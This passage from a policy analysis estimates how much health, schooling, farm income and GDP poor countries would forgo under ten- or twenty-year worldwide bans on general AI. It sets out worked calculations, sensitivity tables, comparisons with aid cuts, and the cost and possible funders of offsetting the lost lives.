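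The reply is weaker for people whom existing models serve badly. If a frozen model reached 80% as many Fongbe speakers as a better one and gave each of them 70% of the benefit, it would deliver 56% of the better model's total benefit.

Another reply is that companies and governments could spend the money for general AI on narrow AI instead. Five American technology companies planned to invest about $775 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. If each narrow tool cost $500,000, a thousandth of that would pay for about 1,500 of them. But the companies invest because they expect general AI to be profitable. If a ban removed that prospect, they would probably return the money to shareholders or find another profitable use for it. Governments would have to tax the companies or use their own budgets to fund tools for poor countries.

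Klinova makes a good case for commissioning such tools. She argues that AI designed for poor countries' problems is likely to be narrow, and that markets will not produce enough of it. Even an AI that could discover drugs would not necessarily be used on the diseases of the poor, so general AI would need directed funding too. But she does not propose a ban, and she wants this effort alongside wider access to existing AI.

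Commissioning a tool works best when the buyer can describe the result precisely. A health ministry could offer to pay for a program that reads malaria slides with a given accuracy on a given phone, but it would struggle to write a contract covering whatever a district officer might need. An estimate of what narrow AI could still deliver should therefore count only the tools that somebody would probably fund and maintain under the ban, not all those that engineers could build.

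### Retained shares by kind of ban

The ranges below are judgements for a worldwide ten-year ban. They assume that regulators exempt narrow AI in practice and that a withdrawal also removes tools built on general models. If a withdrawal spared fine-tuned models such as the one behind PROMPTS, its figures would be much closer to those for a freeze. If regulators interpreted a clause on precursors broadly, a ceiling ban would have roughly the effect of a freeze.

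For clinical assistants, the range under a freeze is from 46%, as in the clinic example, to about 85%. Under a withdrawal, clinics would still have reminders and decision trees, which helped Penda before it had a language model. In the farming example, text messages alone delivered four of the seven percentage points of extra yield, or 57%. In the schooling example, adaptive software could deliver up to 83% of a chatbot's effect, but pupils who needed help with writing would lose more.

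The estimate for new medicines is the most uncertain. In the malaria example, narrow AI saved 1.5 of the four years, or 38%, and a freeze would also preserve agents like Robin. The ranges leave out anything that only superintelligence could achieve. If Amodei is right that AI could fit a century of medical progress into a decade, then ten years at the ordinary pace would deliver only about a tenth of that progress, and even a ceiling ban could forgo very large health gains.

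The row for office and business tasks covers ordinary productivity gains and leaves out explosive growth.

| Application | Ceiling ban | Freeze | Withdrawal | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis and eye screening | 100% | 95–100% | 90–100% | Narrow programs already do the work |
| Weather forecasts | 100% | 95–100% | 85–100% | Only explanations in local languages need general AI |
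| Crop breeding | 95–100% | 85–100% | 80–95% | Mostly ordinary statistics, with some help in planning |
| Clinical assistants | 90–100% | 45–85% | 10–40% | Simple reminders cover few conditions |
| Farm advice | 90–100% | 65–90% | 40–65% | Texts and videos replace part of a chatbot |
| Tutoring | 90–100% | 75–95% | 50–85% | Adaptive software works well in maths |
| Translation and voice services | 90–100% | 50–80% | 30–65% | Specialist translators stay, but spoken assistants may not |
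| New medicines and vaccines | 60–95% | 35–65% | 25–45% | Narrow AI designs molecules, general AI plans research |
| Office and business tasks | 90–100% | 40–80% | 10–45% | Many needs are too small for a separate tool |

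## A worked estimate for three kinds of ban

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It applies the formula *B* × *u* × (1 − *r*) to the earlier ranges for benefit, uptake and retained share, for worldwide bans that start now and last ten or twenty years. Many of the inputs are judgements, so readers who disagree with one can substitute their own and recalculate.

### The inputs

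| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year that clinical assistants would avert at full use | 125,000 | 250,000 | 575,000 |
| Major new medicines or vaccines that AI would speed up, per decade | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Years that AI would save on each | – | 4 | 10 |
| Gain per pupil who uses an AI tutor (standard deviations) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gain a year per farm that uses an AI adviser | $16 | $28 | $40 |
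| Extra growth a year (percentage points) | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Uptake after ten years | 10% | 30% | 50% |

**Clinics.** Margaret Kruk and colleagues estimated in 2018 that poor-quality care kills about 5 million people a year in poor countries. The calculation assumes that half of these deaths depended on a decision that an assistant could have checked. In the earlier clinic example, where drugs were in stock, a better assistant averted 14% of the deaths in which an error mattered. It would have averted about 5% if most patients couldn't get treatment. The low case uses 5%, and the middle case uses 10%, roughly the average of 5% and 14%. The high case uses 23%, which requires well-stocked clinics and clinicians who act on most warnings.

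**Medicines.** Each product is assumed to avert as many deaths as the malaria vaccine in the earlier example. With malaria deaths falling by 4% a year, getting that vaccine four years sooner averted 230,000 deaths. The same method gives about 520,000 for ten years. A product counts if AI would have helped to design it during the ban, even though most of the deaths would come later. In the low case, the date of every rollout depends on donor funding, so faster research prevents no deaths.

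The middle gain for schooling is the typical effect of education programmes in poor countries, and the high gain is close to the results in Benin City and Sierra Leone. The farming figures assume that advice raises a $400 maize crop by 4%, 7% or 10% on each of roughly 500 million small farms. The growth figures already allow for adoption, so they need no separate uptake step.

**Uptake.** The poorest countries have the lowest uptake and many of the deaths. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) counts 1.60 million deaths of children under five in low-income countries in 2024 and 2.73 million in lower-middle-income countries. Weighting the earlier uptake figures by these deaths gives 11%, 28% and 51%, which are rounded in the table. In this estimate, uptake rises evenly for ten years and then stays level.

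The low case uses the top of each range for the retained share, the high case the bottom, and the middle case the midpoint. The estimate omits gains from tuberculosis screening, weather forecasts and crop breeding because narrow AI would deliver nearly all of them under any of the bans.

### One result, step by step

The middle estimate of deaths under a ten-year freeze comes from these steps:

1. Half of the 5 million deaths from poor care is 2.5 million a year.
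2. Assistants in every clinic would avert 10% of those, or 250,000 a year.
3. Uptake climbs from 0 to 30% over ten years, so it averages 15%. Over the decade, that makes 250,000 × 10 × 0.15 = 375,000 deaths averted without the ban.
4. A freeze retains 65% of the gain in clinics and loses 35%, or about 131,000 deaths.
5. Two medicines, each four years sooner, would avert 2 × 230,000 = 460,000 deaths.
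6. A freeze retains half of the gain from medicines and loses the other half, or 230,000 deaths.
7. The total is 361,000, which rounds to 360,000.

### The results

Each cell gives the low, middle and high cases in that order. The schooling figures are averages over all years of the ban and all pupils, including those who would never have used an AI tutor.

| Forgone gain | Ban | Ten years | Twenty years |
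|---|---|---|---|
| Health (deaths not averted) | Ceiling | 0 / 120,000 / 1.2 million | 0 / 260,000 / 2.5 million |
| | Freeze | 9,000 / 360,000 / 2.5 million | 28,000 / 850,000 / 5.8 million |
| | Withdrawal | 38,000 / 580,000 / 3.2 million | 110,000 / 1.4 million / 7.8 million |
| Schooling (standard deviations per pupil) | Ceiling | 0 / 0.001 / 0.006 | 0 / 0.001 / 0.009 |
| | Freeze | 0 / 0.002 / 0.016 | 0 / 0.003 / 0.023 |
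| | Withdrawal | 0 / 0.005 / 0.031 | 0.001 / 0.007 / 0.047 |
| Farm income (total over the ban) | Ceiling | 0 / $1 billion / $5 billion | 0 / $3 billion / $15 billion |
| | Freeze | $0.4 billion / $5 billion / $18 billion | $1 billion / $14 billion / $53 billion |
| | Withdrawal | $1 billion / $10 billion / $30 billion | $4 billion / $30 billion / $90 billion |
| GDP (shortfall in the last year) | Ceiling | 0 / 0.1% / 0.8% | 0 / 0.3% / 1.5% |
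| | Freeze | 0.1% / 1.1% / 4.5% | 0.1% / 2.3% / 8.8% |
| | Withdrawal | 0.2% / 2.1% / 6.7% | 0.3% / 4.1% / 12.9% |

GDP already includes the farm income, so adding those two lines together would count that income twice. The low and high cases are less likely than they look, because every input would have to be low, or every input high, at the same time.

The twenty-year figures may be too small because they use retained shares that were set for ten years, and those shares would probably shrink during a longer ban. If a freeze retained only 50% of the gain in clinics during the second decade, the middle estimate would rise from 850,000 deaths to about 970,000. The clinic, school and farm figures also count losses only until the ban ends, although AI would need time to catch up afterward.

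The schooling losses are tiny partly because most pupils would not have had an AI tutor. A pupil who would have used one loses 0.015 standard deviations under a freeze in the middle case. Withdrawal could even raise average scores if it stopped enough pupils from copying their homework from chatbots.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle estimate of 360,000 deaths under a ten-year freeze and changes one input at a time.

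| Input | Change | Deaths not averted |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines and vaccines that AI would speed up | 0 to 5 | 130,000 to 710,000 |
| Years that AI would save on each | 0 to 10 | 130,000 to 650,000 |
| Relevant deaths that a clinical assistant would avert | 5% to 23% | 300,000 to 530,000 |
| Uptake in all clinics | 10% to 50% | 270,000 to 450,000 |
| Retained share in clinics | 85% to 45% | 290,000 to 440,000 |
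| Retained share in medicines | 65% to 35% | 290,000 to 430,000 |
| Uptake in low-income countries only | 5% to 35% | 350,000 to 390,000 |

Drug discovery affects the estimate most. If five products each arrive ten years sooner, the estimate reaches 1.4 million deaths with everything else at its middle value. Uptake in the poorest countries matters a great deal to the people who live there, but it barely changes the total, because most of the deaths in the calculation occur elsewhere and the medicines don't depend on people having phones.

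Amodei's forecast would change the result far more than any input in the table. Tuberculosis, malaria and neglected tropical diseases kill about 1.86 million people a year. If AI could end those deaths among the 60% of people whom new products reached, a ten-year delay would lead to about 11 million deaths at today's death rates. Ordinary research might still prevent a tenth of them, leaving about 10 million. Even a ceiling ban could cause that many deaths. A 10% chance that the forecast is right would therefore add about a million deaths to the expected toll of each kind of ban. That addition is nearly three times the middle estimate for a freeze.

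The GDP shortfall depends most on how much growth general AI would have added. Under a ten-year freeze, the shortfall is 0.1% if AI would have added 0.03 percentage points a year and 3.0% if it would have added 0.8. Changing the retained share has less effect, with the shortfall varying between 0.6% and 1.7%. A column in Semafor argues that today's models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. If so, the retained share would be near the top of its range and the shortfall close to 0.6%.

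General AI might also have made some countries poorer by taking their export jobs. According to the World Bank, one large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. In the earlier hypothetical case, where AI reduces growth by 0.2 points a year, a ten-year freeze would leave a country 0.8% richer. But that case would need a probability above about 60% to eliminate the expected loss from a freeze. Such a high probability is plausible for a country that depends on call centres, but not for poor countries as a group. Even under its worst-case estimates, the World Bank expects AI to raise their potential growth above the average of the early 2020s.

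The schooling estimate depends most on the size of the tutor's effect, and the farming estimate depends most on uptake. Under a ten-year freeze, the estimated farming loss of $5 billion falls to $1.6 billion if uptake is 10% and rises to $7.9 billion if it is 50%.

### Existing models and future ones

A freeze or a ceiling ban would remove only the benefits of better models that nobody has released. A withdrawal would also remove the benefits of existing models, which researchers can test today. The table divides the middle estimates of losses from a ten-year withdrawal into these two parts.

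| Outcome | Loss from existing models | Loss from future models | Best evidence on existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 220,000 deaths | 360,000 deaths | Fewer errors, but no clear fall in deaths |
| Schooling | 0.003 | 0.002 | Higher scores after six to eight weeks |
| Farm income | $5 billion | $5 billion | No finished trial of a farm chatbot |
| GDP | 0.9% | 1.1% | Faster work in some jobs |

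Even the losses from existing models are partly forecasts. The trials in Benin City and Sierra Leone measured how much a chatbot helped the pupils who used it, but the calculation assumes how many others would use one. The estimate of 220,000 deaths rests on a chain of assumptions about what fewer errors would do, and on a guess at how much existing research agents speed up drug development. The measured evidence is therefore stronger for a loss of learning under a withdrawal than for any number of deaths.

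The losses under a freeze may still be real. General models have improved very quickly, and the middle case is much more reasonable than a forecast that they would stop improving without a freeze. But the claim that a freeze would kill 360,000 people is a prediction about future technology, and anyone who makes it should say so.

### Child deaths and aid cuts

About 4.9 million children died before age five in 2024, including 2.3 million newborns, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). The middle estimate for a ten-year freeze averages 36,000 deaths a year at all ages, equal to 0.7% of those child deaths. The high estimate equals about 5%.

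Most of these children die of causes that doctors already know how to prevent. The death rate for children under five is 40.8 per 1,000 births in low- and middle-income countries and 5.1 in high-income ones, so GiveWell calculates that matching the rich countries' rate would avert 87.5% of the deaths. Doing so would require no new technology, but it would take a great deal of money and decades of work on clinics, water and roads.

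The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 offer a closer comparison, because they also resulted from a policy decision. Researchers led by a team at the Federal University of Bahia in Brazil examined data from 93 poor countries and projected 9.4 million preventable deaths by 2030 in the milder case (Healthbeat's *A warning on the price of aid cuts* (2026)) and about 23 million in the severe case (CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*). The milder figure is 26 times the middle estimate for a ten-year freeze and higher than the worst case for a twenty-year withdrawal.

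The Center for Global Development looked only at American cuts. It multiplied the fall in spending by the average number of lives each dollar had saved, and estimated between 500,000 and 1 million deaths for 2025. One year of American cuts may therefore have led to more deaths than a decade-long freeze would in the middle case. Using new spending commitments instead of money already paid out raises the range to between 670,000 and 1.6 million.

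These figures are estimates too. The Center for Global Development calls any count of the deaths guesswork until somebody collects systematic data on the ground. It also assumes a retained share of zero, since its method doesn't allow for other donors or governments stepping in. American health aid to Nigeria may have fallen by about $500 million, after which Nigeria's lawmakers added $200 million to the health budget. If each new dollar does as much good as a dollar of the lost aid, Nigeria retained up to 40% of the benefit.

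### The cost of saving as many lives another way

Some existing programmes save lives very cheaply. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost per life saved at about $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for bed nets. The Center for Global Development estimates that American health aid averaged $3,457 per life saved, while humanitarian and food aid averaged $17,837.

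The cost per life rises as donors fund the best opportunities, and GiveWell (2024) generally expects it to keep rising. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, is increasing its 2026 funding for GiveWell-recommended programmes to $1 billion. To spend more across its health and development work, it has halved the benefit it requires from each dollar, so it will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The table therefore shows both a cost of $4,500 per life and double that, $9,000.

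| Ban and case | Deaths to offset | At $4,500 each | At $9,000 each | Yearly cost at $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ceiling ban, middle | 120,000 | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Ten-year freeze, middle | 360,000 | $1.6 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Ten-year withdrawal, middle | 580,000 | $2.6 billion | $5.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Ten-year freeze, high | 2.5 million | $11 billion | $22 billion | $2.2 billion |
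| Twenty-year withdrawal, high | 7.8 million | $35 billion | $70 billion | $3.5 billion |

Charities could probably offset the losses in the middle cases. GiveWell expects the $427 million it directed in its 2025 reporting year to save about 86,000 lives, more than twice the yearly loss in the middle case for a freeze. Charities could also pay for newer programmes, such as giving azithromycin, a common antibiotic, to young children in high-mortality areas, which cut child deaths by about 14% in a large trial. Coefficient Giving is now helping to fund this treatment for infants in Burkina Faso.

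The high cases would be harder to offset. Even at $9,000 per life, offsetting the 10 million deaths implied by Amodei's forecast would cost about $9 billion a year, nearly as much as the $10 billion the United States originally budgeted for global health in 2025. There are enough preventable deaths for a programme of that size, but the cost per life would probably be much higher once the cheapest opportunities ran out.

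The programmes would also save different people from those who would die because of the ban. A bed net in Mali does not help a man in Peru who would have lived if a clinic had noticed his heart failure. But the programmes mostly save young children, so saving the same number of lives would usually add more years of healthy life. The spending offsets the ban's health losses only if it would not have happened anyway.

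### Who could pay

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to share AI's profits with poorer countries. Most would work badly under a ban, because they pay out when AI makes money.

Under the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable share of the world's output. A ban that prevented explosive growth would also keep profits below that threshold, so they would donate nothing. Under an AI growth bond, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. This would protect poor countries if AI otherwise enriched only its owners, but if a ban made the shares fall, the fund would shrink just when those countries needed it.

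Companies could also share ordinary profits from models they were still allowed to sell. But Dennis and colleagues warn that shareholders may object, and voluntary promises have not lasted well. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, then dropped the cap in 2025.

Governments are a more promising source, since they can tax any industry and already have aid agencies. The yearly cost of offsetting a freeze in the middle case is about 0.04% of what five American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The obstacle is governments' willingness to pay. Only five of 31 OECD countries met the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023, and the OECD forecasts that health aid could fall by up to 60% from its 2022 peak. Private donors provide only about 5% of humanitarian and development aid, according to Healthbeat, so they could cover the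 middle cases but not the aid cuts as well. Coefficient Giving also warns that the future donations it expects depend on very volatile assets. If those assets include shares in AI companies, a ban could reduce the donations.

A fixed payment written into the ban would be the best scheme. Scher and colleagues already suggest offering benefits to countries that join their proposed treaty. The treaty's leading members could add, say, $500 million a year for proven health programmes, which would more than cover the middle cases for a ceiling ban and a freeze. The payment should not depend on AI profits or replace existing aid. Poor countries would have good reason to ask for it before signing, because they would have little leverage afterwards.

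The health loss is also the easiest to offset. By contrast, making up a 1.1% shortfall in GDP across all poor countries would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, far more than any benefit-sharing proposal would provide.

### Checking someone else's estimate

Anyone who meets a large number for the cost of a ban, or a reassuringly small one, can test it with a few questions:

1. Which AI would the ban forbid, for how long, and in which countries?
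2. Does the estimate compare the ban with a realistic future, in which existing treatments, schools and narrow AI also improve?
3. How many people would actually use the technology and benefit from it?
4. Did a trial measure deaths, learning or income, or only accuracy, satisfaction or exposure?
5. How much of the gain depends on AI that does not yet exist?
6. Does the ban delay the gain or prevent it, and when does the count stop?
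7. Does the total count the same income twice, or mix ordinary dollars with dollars adjusted for local prices?
8. Does it subtract the harms and job losses that the ban would avoid?
9. Which single assumption would change the answer most, and what is the evidence for it?

Suppose a campaigner says that general AI in clinics could save 5 million lives a year in poor countries, so a ten-year freeze would kill 50 million people. Even if 5 million is right at full use, the total falls to 7.5 million if uptake rises steadily from zero to 30% over the decade. If existing models and other means could still save 65% of those lives, the loss is 2.6 million. The 5 million figure needs the closest scrutiny, because it equals all the deaths that Kruk and colleagues attribute to poor care.
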